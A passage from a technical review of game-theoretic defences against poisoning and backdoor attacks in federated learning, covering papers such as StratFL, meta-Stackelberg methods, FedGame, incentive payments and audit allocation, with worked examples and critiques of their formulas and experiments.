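The client behaves honestly at a = 0, returns the model unchanged at a = 0.5, and pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction at a = 1. The server chooses how much weight to give each client.

The server picks client weights that minimise the combined model's expected error on a private dataset. The attacker tries to maximise the model's error on its own dataset, minus a penalty that grows as the server gives the attacker's clients less weight. The paper uses low weight as a proxy for detection. A factor λ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much the attacker cares about staying hidden.

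Each side forms beliefs about the other from the last five rounds. The server compares each client's model with the previous shared model, and the attacker compares the new shared model with its own clients' models to infer how much weight the server gave them. Each side then adjusts its choices in small steps in the direction that improves its own objective.

### The sign of the server's belief

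The server expects an honest client to reduce the error by at least 1%. For each client and round it calculates

score = σ(0.99 · E_old − E_client)

where E_old is the error of the previous shared model, E_client is the error of the client's model and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The average score over five rounds is supposed to be the probability that the client is compromised.

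As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. Suppose the previous error was 1.00, an honest client lowers it to 0.80 and an attacker raises it to 1.50. The honest client's score is σ(0.19) = 0.55 and the attacker's is σ(−0.51) = 0.38, so the server would rate the honest client as more likely to be compromised. This contradicts the paper's text, in which a client that performs worse than the old model counts as compromised and a stronger attack raises the score. Swapping the two terms inside σ fixes this and gives 0.45 for the honest client and 0.62 for the attacker.

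The paper reports good results, so its code probably either has the right sign or hardly relies on these beliefs. The second is possible because the server has the clients' actual models and can test any set of weights on its private data without guessing what the attacker did.

Even with the sign corrected, the score is a poor detector of occasional attacks. If the attacker in this example behaves honestly for four rounds and attacks in the fifth, its average is 0.49, only slightly above the honest client's 0.45. After five more honest rounds, the server has no record of the attack. The score also barely distinguishes attackers from honest clients late in training, when errors are small. If the previous error was 0.05, an honest client with an error of 0.045 and an attacker with an error of 0.06 both score within 0.005 of 0.50.

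### The claimed 10% gain

In the experiments, ten clients trained models on MNIST and CIFAR10 over 50 rounds, and the attacker controlled between one and nine of the clients. *StratFL* compares its method with plain averaging and several defences, including Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, and reports a 10% improvement in accuracy.

It doesn't specify which defence, dataset or number of attackers the 10% gain refers to. On MNIST, all the methods stayed at about 99% accuracy with up to four attackers among the ten clients, so the gain can't have come from those cases. The median and trimmed mean fell to 10% accuracy once half the clients were hostile, while the new method stayed above 99% with seven attackers. On CIFAR10, every method became less accurate as attackers were added, and the new one reportedly stayed ahead. Much of the advantage therefore appears when at least half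 the clients are attackers. Few groups of hospitals would keep training together in that situation, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic share of compromised phones far below 1%.

The comparison with FLTrust is also uneven. FLTrust did better when nearly all the clients were hostile. The paper attributes this to training on the server's own data, which it calls an unreasonable assumption for most federations. But the paper's own method requires the server to hold 1,000 private examples and test every client on them.

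The experiments may not have tested much waiting, either. According to the paper, the server's weights settled within ten rounds, and the attacker then kept its strength constant for the remaining 40, which makes it a steady attacker. A fairer test would include an attacker that behaves honestly for 30 rounds and then strikes at full strength, since the server's five-round memory would contain no evidence against it.

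The server's client weights were least accurate when there was only one attacker, which is the most plausible case for a small federation. Their mean squared error stayed at about 0.01, compared with nearly zero when there were more attackers. If the error came entirely from the one compromised client, as the paper suggests, that client's weight was still off by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

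### Adding the cost of a check

The server's objective in *StratFL* has no penalty for checking, and the server tests its clients in every round, which takes 10,000 predictions with ten clients and 1,000 examples. Adding a penalty of c_D for each round in which it tests them could make it worthwhile to skip some rounds. A server with well-calibrated beliefs could then check only when its estimated probability of an attack is above 20%, the break-even rate from the inspection game.

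A patient attacker would exploit this rule by behaving well until the estimate fell below 20%, attacking while the server wasn't checking, and then stopping. A longer memory makes the attacker wait longer, but a hospital that takes part in every round anyway loses little by waiting.

The server should therefore use its beliefs only to check more often. A suspicious round can justify raising the rate above 83%, but a long quiet spell doesn't justify dropping below 83%, because an attack then becomes worthwhile again.

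## Choosing the check against an attacker who learns

A server usually has several checks to choose from, and most have settings it can change from round to round, such as how many extreme values a trimmed mean discards. An attacker who works out which check is running will pick an attack that gets past it. The server therefore has to decide when to run checks, when to switch between them, and how to tune them.

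### Two checks and two attacks

Suppose check A works best against a blunt attack and check B against a quiet one. The table gives illustrative probabilities that an attack succeeds.

| | Blunt attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Check A | 10% | 40% |
| Check B | 30% | 20% |

If 80% of past attacks were blunt, the server would expect 16% of attacks to succeed against check A and 28% against check B, so it would always run A. Attackers who notice this will switch to the quiet attack and succeed 40% of the time. The server can prevent this by picking the check at random in each checked round, with probability 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. Both attacks then succeed 25% of the time, so an attacker gains nothing by learning the odds.

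This protects the server from an attacker who can use either attack, but some attackers know only one. If the server could recognise an attacker who knew only the blunt attack, it could switch to A and cut the attack's success rate from 25% to 10%. In *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) propose a method in which the server prepares for strong adaptive attackers before training begins, then adjusts to the attacker it meets.

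### Hidden types and the Markov game

In this method, an attack's type consists of its aim (untargeted poisoning or a backdoor), its technique, and details such as the trigger (the pattern in an input that sets off a backdoor). The server doesn't know the type, but it has a list of possible types and a probability for each.

Training is then a Markov game, in which both sides' actions determine how the state, here the shared model, changes from one round to the next. In each round, the attacker chooses the updates that its clients send. The server chooses how to aggregate updates and how to clean up the model afterwards, for example by pruning parts of the network that a backdoor might use. The clean-up doesn't affect training, because the server applies it only to copies that it hands out at the end or to clients who leave.

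The server's reward in each round is higher when the cleaned-up model makes fewer errors, and the attacker's reward depends on its type. Both sides maximise their total reward over the whole run, with later rounds counting for less. Neither reward accounts for the computation a check requires.

In *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) have the server tune existing checks, because there are far too many possible ways of combining updates to search. Against untargeted poisoning, the server sets the share to trim, the maximum length of an update and a threshold for how similar the updates' directions are. Against backdoors, it sets the maximum length, the amount of random noise to add and the strength of the clean-up.

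### Learning a policy in simulation

The server can't learn these settings by trial and error on the real model, because mistakes would damage it. Instead, the server uses a simulated federation to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing the settings from the current state. To stand in for the clients' data, a generative model produces artificial data from a few real examples (100 for handwritten digits and 200 for CIFAR10 in the experiments). The server also needs rough upper bounds on the share of malicious clients and on how much clients' data differ.

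The simulated attackers include some that learn by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error aimed at a long-term reward. Pre-training repeats four steps.

1. The server samples several attack types.
2. For each type, it adjusts a copy of its policy slightly, using the results of simulated play.
3. It trains an attacker of that type against the adjusted policy.
4. It works out how each adjusted policy should change to do better against its trained attacker, and moves the original policy in the average of those directions.

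During the real run, the server keeps adjusting the policy for a fixed number of rounds, 50 for the digits and 100 for CIFAR10. Li and colleagues argue there is time for this because servers often wait up to ten minutes for clients to respond.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

The server is the leader in a Stackelberg game. It commits to a starting policy π and a way of adjusting it, and solves

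maximise over π: E_ξ [ J(π + η·g_ξ, a_ξ) ]

Here ξ is the attack type, E_ξ is the average over types, J is the server's total reward, g_ξ is the adjustment based on play against type ξ, and η is the step size. The attack a_ξ is the best response to the adjusted policy. The server evaluates a starting policy by its results after adjustment.

This can change which setting the server should start with. Suppose the best share to trim is 10% against one attack and 30% against another. A server that can never adjust might choose 20%. But if the server would detect the first attack and correct its setting at once, but could not detect the second, it should start at 30%.

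The mathematical guarantee is fairly weak. Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm gets within ε of a first-order equilibrium, where neither side can gain much from a small change to its policy, though a large change might still help. The number of steps grows as 1/ε² and the number of simulated runs per step as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many runs. The theorem covers a version of the algorithm that needs second derivatives, but the experiments use a simpler one that doesn't.

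The proof also assumes that whatever helps one side hurts the other. That is true of untargeted poisoning, but someone planting a backdoor usually wants the model to work well on ordinary inputs.

### Results on attacks from the simulated set

The experiments used 100 clients, with ten selected per round. Usually ten clients were malicious in untargeted attacks and five in backdoor attacks, but backdoor attacks in which several clients each planted part of a trigger used 20. The table shows results on CIFAR10 after 500 rounds. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on ordinary images and the second is the backdoor's success rate, both in percent. With ten classes, chance would produce a success rate of about 10%.

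| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLTrust with neuron clipping | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71, 10 | 71, 11 | 71, 11 | 71, 10 |
| Untargeted | 14, 3 | 68, 11 | 67, 10 | 69, 6 |
| Backdoor | 71, 100 | 71, 100 | 71, 11 | 71, 1 |
| Split backdoor | 70, 78 | 70, 80 | 66, 99 | 67, 28 |
| Untargeted and backdoor | 31, 82 | 69, 100 | 68, 3 | 69, 0 |
| Untargeted and split backdoor | 11, 18 | 70, 76 | 60, 84 | 69, 21 |

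Meta-RL, a simpler learned policy trained only against attackers that don't adapt, was the only defence in the table that kept accuracy high and held every backdoor below 30%. It had trained on every attack in the table, at least individually, so these results show how well it handles familiar attacks.

The comparison also used fixed random seeds, so it does not show how much the results vary. For FLTrust with neuron clipping (a limit on how strongly parts of the network can respond), the original figures with no attack and with the ordinary backdoor are identical to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

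### How strongly to plant a backdoor

The meta-Stackelberg method needs a lot of simulation because the attacker can send any update. Other researchers narrow the attacker's choice to one quantity, how strongly to plant a backdoor. A stronger backdoor works more reliably but makes the update easier to spot.

In *FedGame*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023) treat this as a minimax game, in which the server minimises the harm that the attacker tries to maximise. The server rates how genuine each client seems and weights that client's update accordingly. They prove that, under assumptions they call mild, a model trained with this defence during an attack stays close to one trained without an attack.

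That result concerns the distance between two models, and a backdoor may need only a small change to the model. An operator should also check that the assumptions of any such theorem fit their own model before relying on it. For example, the error floor that Yin and colleagues derived holds for strongly convex problems, and training a neural network is not strongly convex.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, give a version that is easy to solve by hand. A malicious client poisons a share ρ of its training data. The server chooses a strictness λ and gives the client the weight

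(R + θ − λρ) / C

where R is the client's reputation, θ is a threshold and C is a constant that stands in for the sum over all clients. If harm is proportional to weight times ρ, the attacker maximises

[(R + θ)ρ − λρ²] / C

The slope of this expression is (R + θ − 2λρ)/C. Setting it to zero gives the attacker's best response,

ρ = (R + θ) / (2λ)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Take a client with R = 0.8 and θ = 0.4. An honest client with that reputation has a weight of 1.2/C.

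| Strictness λ | Share poisoned | Weight × C | Harm × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 |

Wehbi and colleagues state that greater strictness lowers the attacker's weight, but once λ exceeds 0.6 in this example, the attacker always keeps half the weight of an honest client. Harm falls only because the attacker poisons less data.

### What the simplified objective leaves out

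For any given ρ, a higher λ reduces the harm and carries no penalty for the server, so the server's best choice is always the highest λ available, whatever the attacker does. The game therefore can't be used to decide how strict the check should be. Wehbi and colleagues set the maximum λ to 1 after weighing detection against false alarms outside the game.

Adding false alarms to the objective would fix this. If they cost 0.25λ in the units of the last column, the server minimises

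0.36/λ + 0.25λ

and the best strictness is 1.2. The server could estimate the 0.25 by applying the check to clients it trusts and measuring how much weight they lose.

The assumption that harm grows in proportion to ρ is harder to fix. Suppose a backdoor works fully when a client poisons 10% of its data. At λ = 1 the attacker can stop there and keep a weight of 1.1/C, or 92% of an honest client's. The formula predicts that the attacker will poison 60%, so a server that relies on it will test its defence against a much higher poisoning rate than the attacker needs.

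In the experiments, the attackers chose ρ by the formula. Of 300 clients learning to recognise traffic signs, 40 took part in each round, and up to 30% of those were malicious. After 100 rounds, the backdoors succeeded 1.1% to 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 76% for two earlier defences and 100% for plain averaging. Accuracy stayed between about 95% and 98%. The defence worked well against these attackers, but an attacker who tried several values of ρ and kept the best might have done better.

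In a separate test on one of the same datasets, Wehbi and colleagues got 16% with the recommended settings, which is outside the reported range. Slightly different settings gave between 21% and 45% with no clear pattern, so chance probably affects the results considerably.

As printed, the server's reputation formula adds a score for how much a client's updates vary, so it gives erratic clients a better reputation, although the aim is to reward consistent ones. The game also treats reputation (R) as fixed, but an attacker can earn a high reputation by behaving honestly before attacking.

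### Learning which rule to use

A server can also learn during training which existing rule works best. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that observes current conditions, picks one action and learns from the reward for that action alone. In each round, it chooses among plain averaging, the median and Krum. It predicts each rule's reward from three measurements and adds a bonus for rules it has rarely tried in similar conditions.

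The reward is the gain in accuracy on the server's own test data minus a weight times a penalty for the rule's computation. Few other methods count computation, but the penalties here are assumed values of 0.1 for averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum.

The experiments had 20 clients, five of them malicious. With very uneven data and a blunt attack, the learned choice reached 28.7% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 27.4% for the median alone, 20.2% for averaging and 10.0% for Krum. When attackers disguised their updates by scaling them to the average length of honest ones, averaging reached 39.4%, the learned choice 38.8% and the median 33.3%. In a third test, meant to suit Krum, Krum came last at 40.0%, despite the paper's claim that it was the best fixed rule there.

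Haque and colleagues report that the server used plain averaging in 92% of rounds at the lowest weight on cost and 94% at the three higher weights. This contradicts their claim that raising the weight makes the server more cautious and leads it to use robust rules more often.

This follows from the formula, which at a weight of 0.5 penalises the median by 0.15 more than averaging. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, the median has to add 15 more percentage points of accuracy than averaging in a single round to be worth choosing. A higher weight penalises robust rules further. The algorithm hardly used robust rules under the disguised attack, so the claim that it had learned to protect the model's integrity there is not supported.

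A better reward would use measured costs and count each one only once. In the running example, a check costs $1,200, but $700 of that is lost accuracy, which the accuracy term already counts. The server should therefore convert accuracy into dollars and subtract only the remaining $500.

### Learning how much to trust each client

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses reinforcement learning to weight individual clients. The server reconstructs approximate training data from each client's update and computes four scores. Three are pairwise comparisons between the client's current data, its earlier data and the average across clients. The fourth measures how well the reconstruction worked.

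The policy decides how much each score counts and the minimum total a client needs to be included in the round. A client that repeatedly falls below this minimum loses further weight. The idea is that an honest client's data look similar from round to round, while an attacker's don't.

| Method | What the server observes | Reward | Computing cost in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Variation in update lengths, agreement in direction, length of the average update | Gain in accuracy minus cost | Yes, with assumed values |
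| Wang and colleagues | Four similarity scores for each client | Fall in the model's error | No |

Wang and colleagues report that their method reached 75% accuracy on CIFAR10 when 20 of 100 clients were malicious and the attack itself used reinforcement learning. FLTrust reached 65%, and the median, Krum and norm-bounding all stayed around 9%, no better than guessing. Against three attacks that don't learn, the new method beat the best alternative by only one to three points, so its extra computing is easiest to justify when a learning attacker is a realistic threat.

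They report that the new method increases time per round by 21% on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR10, averaged over the alternatives. But the CIFAR10 average includes Krum, which was unusually slow in their tests at 8.7 seconds. The new method took 7.2 seconds and the median 3.5, so a server switching from the median would roughly double its time per round. Krum was the fastest rule in the *SpectralKrum* timings, which is another reason for operators to time the rules on their own systems.

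Reconstructing clients' data also undermines a main purpose of federated learning. Zhang, Fan and colleagues treated exactly this as an attack by the server.

The experiments cover only untargeted poisoning. Someone planting a backdoor could train on the same altered data every round and look consistent, though the comparison with other clients might still expose them. Wang and colleagues leave for future work attacks designed to keep the reconstructed data stable.

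### When the attack is outside the simulated set

Suppose the server in the first example mixes checks A and B correctly, but an attacker finds a third attack that succeeds 70% of the time against A and 60% against B. This attack succeeds 62.5% of the time against the mix, instead of the 25% the server planned for. At the running example's attack cost of 0.3, attacking in a checked round was unprofitable, but now it is profitable even if the server checks every round.

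The meta-Stackelberg experiments include such a failure. Meta-RL, which was trained only on attacks that don't adapt, was slow to adapt to an attacker using reinforcement learning on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR10. The full method, which was trained against learning attackers, worked against them. It also worked against an untargeted attack absent from its training, doing only slightly worse than a version trained on that attack.

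Backdoors were harder to defend against. When the server knew the target label but not the trigger, it trained on artificial triggers designed to be as damaging as possible, but the real backdoor still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. When the server knew the trigger but not the label, the defence was unstable because it sometimes guarded the wrong label. Results improved when the server reconstructed clients' data and the trigger during training, but this raises the same privacy problem as Wang and colleagues' method.

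Li and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse a policy can do against an unseen attack. The limit depends on the total variation distance between attacks, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. But the distance applies to the whole run. Suppose a new attack has a 1% chance in each round of doing something that no simulated attack ever does. Over 500 rounds the chance that this happens at least once is

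1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%

so the distance is at least 0.993, close to its maximum of 1. The theorem then allows the server's reward to change by almost its full range. It is useful only for attacks that are nearly identical to simulated ones over the entire run.

A patient attacker can also exploit the adjustment period. If the server stops adjusting after 100 rounds, the attacker can behave honestly until then and attack afterwards. The simulated attackers choose their updates from the current model alone, without the memory that *StratFL* gives its attacker. The server should keep adjusting until release and also simulate attackers who wait.

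An operator can estimate this weakness before training by leaving a whole family of attacks, such as all backdoors, out of pre-training and then testing the policy on that family. Leaving out only one backdoor could hide the weakness, because a policy trained on a close variant may do well on it and still fail on an unfamiliar attack.

### Matching the method to the server

Under secure aggregation, none of these methods works without modification, so the server should rely on limiting the size of updates inside the encryption.

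A server that can see updates but can't run many simulations should test two or three ordinary checks against several attacks. It should then choose among the checks at random, with probabilities that make the attacks equally successful, as in the first example. The server doesn't learn these probabilities during training, so an attacker can't manipulate them. If the server has trustworthy test data and is mainly worried about untargeted poisoning, it can instead use a bandit with measured losses. A bandit is a poor choice against backdoors, because a successful backdoor hardly changes the accuracy the bandit learns from.

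Reputation methods suit hospitals or banks that return every round, but not phones. The operator should set the check's strictness by measuring false alarms, and should test the check against attackers who first build a good reputation.

The meta-Stackelberg method makes sense when the operator can list the likely attacks, has a few hundred representative examples and can pay for many simulated runs. The inspection game gives a rough budget for pre-training. In the running example, the server's expected loss is c_D · r_A/Δ, or $1,600 per round. If pre-training lowers r_D from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss falls to $1,371 per round, which saves about $114,000 over 500 rounds. If the new check also raises computing costs from $200 to $300 per round checked, the saving drops to about $57,000. Pre-training is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves, and the operator has to estimate r_D from attacks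 that the policy did not train on.

Whichever method the server uses, it should keep limiting the size of every update. A learned policy may tighten that limit but never remove it, in case the policy responds wrongly to an unfamiliar attack.

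## Choosing whom to audit and what penalty follows

Even the best available check can't deter an attacker whose costs are low enough. In the running example, an attack costs 0.3 and succeeds 20% of the time against a check, so attacking a checked round loses money. But an employee of a member hospital might be able to attack for only 0.1. That attacker expects to gain 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a checked round, or $1,000 if a success is worth $10,000, and will attack even if the server checks every round. The server loses 0.32 per round and can't check more often, so it needs a penalty.

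### The penalty condition

Suppose the server pays each client w per round and audits it with probability a. An audit flags an attacker with probability q and an honest client with probability f. A flagged client loses its payment and suffers a further sanction S, such as a fine. If an attack gains the client B on average, after its costs, the expected payoffs per round are

honest: w − a · f · (w + S)

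attacking: w + B − a · q · (w + S)

Honesty pays at least as well when

a(q − f)(w + S) ≥ B

With q = 0.9, f = 0.05, w = 10, S = 0 and B = 4, the audit probability must be at least 4/8.5 = 0.47. If B is 10, withholding payment isn't enough even when the server audits every round, because the left side can't exceed 8.5. The server must then add a sanction S of at least 1.8.

False alarms weaken deterrence because a client that may lose its payment anyway has less reason to act honestly. If the false-alarm rate f rises to 0.3, the server must audit 67% of the time. If an audit flags honest clients as often as attackers, no penalty deters poisoning.

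A server with few auditors could audit less often and impose a larger penalty. If w + S is 1,000 instead of 10, an audit probability of 0.47% is enough to deter poisoning. At the minimum audit rate, an honest client loses an average of f · B/(q − f), or about 0.24 per round, regardless of the penalty's size. But with the larger penalty, that client has an 11% chance of losing 1,000 at some point in 500 rounds, and few hospitals would join on those terms.

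Excluding a client also penalizes it, because it loses its future earnings, but this penalty shrinks as training goes on. If a client earns 8 per round after costs, expelling it with 100 rounds left costs it 800, and expelling it after the last round costs it nothing. This is a serious weakness because late poisoning can be the most damaging kind. The server can fix it by withholding payments until it has audited the final rounds, so that a client owed 1,000 still has that much to lose in the last round.

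### A payment scheme with no gain from sabotage

*A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) penalizes clients only by withholding payment. It models each round as a Bayesian game, in which players don't know one another's types. A client is either benevolent or malicious and sends either an honest or a poisoned update. The server knows what share of clients are malicious but not which ones.

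The server tests every client's model on 200 private examples. If the model's loss, a measure of its errors, is below 2.5, the server pays the client 10 and includes the model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the model. Taking part costs each client 2, so an honest client that passes gains 8 and a poisoner that fails loses 2. Commey and colleagues prove that honest clients gain from taking part if the payment exceeds their cost divided by their chance of passing. They also prove that a poisoner does worse by taking part than by staying away if poisoned updates almost never pass.

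In the penalty condition, this scheme has a = 1, w = 10, S = 0 and B = 0. Both types of client receive payment minus cost, so a malicious client gains nothing from damaging the model and has no reason to attack.

Suppose instead that the attacker gains G from each poisoned update that passes. The server discards the updates that fail, so the attacker gets G only with probability 1 − q, and honesty pays if

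(q − f) · w ≥ (1 − q) · G

With q = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the scheme deters attackers whose G is up to 85, more than eight times the payment. Filtering and withholding payment therefore work well together against attacks the test can detect. But a backdoor barely changes the loss on clean examples, so q is close to f and the payment deters almost nobody. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

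The threshold of 2.5 is also very loose. If the loss is the usual cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 and passes. A client could return the server's own model without training it, avoid the cost of 2 and gain 10 instead of 8. In the proof, clients can send only an honest update or a poisoned one, so it doesn't cover this case.

The experiments used 100 clients, 40 rounds and uneven data. Malicious clients shifted every label by one, so a 3 became a 4. The table gives final accuracy when half the clients were malicious.

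| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 43.5% | 35.4% |
| Krum | 81.6% | 0.3% |
| Payment mechanism | 96.7% | 80.7% |

Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far worse than guessing, which suggests that it kept selecting models trained on the shifted labels. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply when half the clients are malicious. Honest clients in the payment mechanism averaged 7.6 to 7.8 instead of 8, which implies that the test rejected about 2% to 4% of honest models.

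The malicious clients attacked in every round regardless of payment, so the experiments measure how well the test filters out a crude attack but do not measure deterrence. The reported payment totals also cannot confirm that attackers went unpaid, because each total is the honest clients' average gain multiplied by all 100 clients and 40 rounds, as if every client were honest.

### Hijacked devices and fresh identities

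The penalty condition assumes that the attacker loses the payment. If the attacker has hijacked someone's phone, the owner loses the payment and the attacker loses only the use of the phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the cost of acquiring and breaking into a phone at about $25. If the server runs the same audit as before in every round, a ban deters only attacks that gain less than 0.85 × $25 = $21.25 per phone. An attack worth $10,000 that needs ten phones gains $1,000 per phone, so the attacker would go ahead. If the server can't recognise returning phones, the attacker can keep using a banned phone and doesn't lose even the $25.

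The ability to open new accounts limits the penalty in a similar way. If an attacker can open one for $1, a ban costs them at most $1 plus any unpaid earnings, and the new account starts with a clean record. The server could demand a deposit that it returns when a client leaves in good standing. This raises S to the size of the deposit, but many honest phone owners would refuse to pay one, and an attacker who hijacks an account risks the owner's deposit instead of their own.

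Hospitals can't easily change their identity to avoid a penalty, but the penalty still may not fall on the attacker. Fining a hospital for an employee's sabotage gives it a reason to secure its systems, which makes attacks harder. The employee cares more about dismissal or prosecution, so S should reflect those consequences when the likely attacker is an insider.

*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) describes an audit for federations of five to fifty named organisations, where a member can be banned or pursued under contract. In each round, the server sends every client 16 unpredictable examples. The client calculates how those examples would change the model it is using and returns a fingerprint of the result. If the client has altered the model, its fingerprint won't match the server's.

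The audit is designed to catch clients that try to learn other members' private data, not poisoners. In tests with up to 50 clients, it caught every instance of two attacks that alter the model, and the fingerprints raised no false alarms. The audit took the server 32 milliseconds per round, so the server can audit every client in every round, and w + S ≥ B is then enough to deter these attacks.

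However, a client can escape detection by answering the challenge with a clean copy of the model and tampering with another copy. A poisoner could do the same, so q would be zero for an attacker who knew about the audit. The audit can also raise false alarms. Different computers give slightly different answers, so the server accepts small mismatches, but answers from graphics processors sometimes differed as much as an attacker's would. The rules therefore require clients to use an ordinary processor and treat a mismatch from a graphics processor as tampering. Unless someone investigates first, a hospital could face legal action over a configuration error.

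### Spreading a limited audit budget

Deterring an attacker with B = 4 requires an audit probability of 0.47, so a federation of 20 such clients needs about nine audits per round. If the server can run only five, the probability falls to 0.25, and w + S must rise from 10 to 18.8 to keep deterring the attacker. When clients differ, the server can audit some more often than others.

*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to direct audits at clients who game their scores, which means raising a measured score without improving the model where it matters. For example, if a server pays clients according to accuracy on a public test, a hospital might train only on the diseases in that test. The hospital wants the payment and doesn't intend to damage the model, but the model can still get worse. The server can respond with the same audits and penalties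 it uses against poisoners.

Their manipulability index measures how much room a set of rules leaves for gaming. For any change in a client's behaviour, let ΔM be the change in the measured score and ΔW the change in true quality. The index is the largest value, over all clients and feasible changes, of

[ΔM]₊ / ([ΔW]₊ + ε)

where [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a client can raise both the score and true quality by 5 points, the ratio is about 1. If it can raise the score by 5 points without improving quality at all, the ratio is 5/ε, which is 50 for ε = 0.1 and 500 for ε = 0.01.

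Once pure gaming is possible, the size of the index depends mostly on ε. The index also treats a change that ruins the model the same as one that leaves quality unchanged, and a backdoor that doesn't affect the score doesn't raise the index. An operator could use the index to compare scoring rules at a fixed ε, but not to identify dangerous clients.

### Sanctions that stop useful cooperation

Kim and colleagues write a client's payoff as V − αD, where V is its gain before penalties, D is its expected rate of detected violations and α is the severity of the sanction. Gaming stops paying when

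α ≥ (V_gaming − V_honest) / (D_gaming − D_honest)

This is the penalty condition in another form, with B as the numerator, a(q − f) as the denominator, and α equal to w + S. The lowest severity that deters harmful gaming is α_min, and α_benign is the severity above which useful cooperation between clients is no longer worthwhile for them.

Suppose two hospitals prepare their data together, which improves the model but makes their updates look suspiciously alike. Each gains 0.5 per round from cooperating, but the chance that an audit flags it rises from 5% to 20%. At an audit probability of 0.47, they will stop cooperating if the penalty exceeds 0.5/(0.47 × 0.15) = 7.1. Deterring the attacker with B = 4 takes a penalty of 10, so any penalty large enough to deter the attacker also stops the hospitals from cooperating.

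This example contradicts Kim and colleagues' claim that α_min never exceeds α_benign. In their proof, they allow for an empty range between the two but still conclude that the order holds. Before increasing the penalty, a server in this position needs an audit that can tell cooperation from attack.

Harsh rules may also drive honest clients away, and each departure can lead to more because a model trained by fewer hospitals is worth less to those that remain. Kim and colleagues therefore propose an automatic switch to a safer policy, such as one with stronger audits or more robust evaluation. The switch changes the whole policy, not only the rule for combining updates. The server switches when participation is both falling and unstable and a large group of clients shows linked anomalies. It switches back only after participation recovers, to avoid alternating between the two policies.

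Because all three signs must appear together, a single careful attacker may never trigger the switch. In the supporting proof, the switch instead happens when participation nears the tipping point where departures start to cascade. An operator is unlikely to know where that point is.

### Greedy selection

To choose whom to audit, Kim and colleagues assign each group of clients a value, such as the expected reduction in gaming from auditing that group. The server starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds the client that raises the value most, until it runs out of audits. If each extra audit adds less value as the group grows, this greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

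The guarantee is a classical result from 1978. Suppose the server has m audits. Adding all the members of the best group would close the gap between the current value and the best value, so at least one member must close at least 1/m of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After m choices, at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e.

Suppose an audit of a hospital also covers its software suppliers. Hospital A uses suppliers 1, 2, 3 and 4, hospital B uses 1, 2 and 5, and hospital C uses 3, 4 and 6. With two audits, the greedy method picks A first and then B or C, covering five suppliers. Auditing B and C would cover all six.

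The greedy method can do much worse if auditing clients together is worth more than the sum of auditing each alone. Suppose two clients each plant half of a backdoor, and an auditor can recognise it only by comparing the halves. Auditing either client alone is worth nothing, so the method may never choose them.

A fixed ranking is also predictable, so a client that knows it ranks too low to be audited can attack safely. The server should first use the penalty condition to set a minimum audit probability for each client, then draw audits at random to meet those minimums, and use the greedy method only for any audits left over.

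### What the gaming experiments tested

Kim and colleagues first ran a simplified simulation without a real model. When 30% of clients were gamers, true quality fell from 0.95 to 0.33 and the measured score from 0.95 to 0.36. Any operator would notice such a drop in the score, although they describe the surface indicators as still healthy.

Raising the sanction fivefold improved quality only from 0.32 to 0.34. Participation hardly changed, which the paper takes as evidence that moderate sanctions don't put off honest clients. But the simulated gamers followed a fixed strategy, so a penalty could make them leave but couldn't change how they acted if they stayed. As with the payment mechanism, the simulation can't show whether penalties deter gaming.

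A second experiment trained a real model on FashionMNIST with 30 clients. The gamers, again 30% of clients, left out five of the ten kinds of clothing and trained to score well on a public test of the other five. Accuracy on that test rose from 86.8% to 97.2%, and overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 88.8%, but accuracy on the five omitted kinds fell from 89.8% to 86.2%. This is better evidence of a hidden loss, because both figures an operator would normally watch improved.

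A server can estimate such losses by auditing a random share of clients. In tests, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.022 with 10% of clients audited and 0.006 with 50%. The loss in the clothing experiment was 0.04, so auditing 10% gives only a rough estimate. At every audit level, the server raised one false alarm across six patterns of gaming and missed none. These tests don't cover the greedy method, because the audited clients were chosen at random.

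In the last experiment, 30% of the 32 clients were malicious and poisoned a model that was learning handwritten characters. Quality meant accuracy on letters, but the server measured only accuracy on digits. Under one defence, poisoning cut accuracy on letters from 51% to 32%. Under another, accuracy on letters was 38% without an attack and 50% with one. Kim and colleagues attribute such reversals to a poor baseline, but in such cases a server that based penalties on measured harm would have rewarded the attackers.

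### Cheap audits that trigger a costly one

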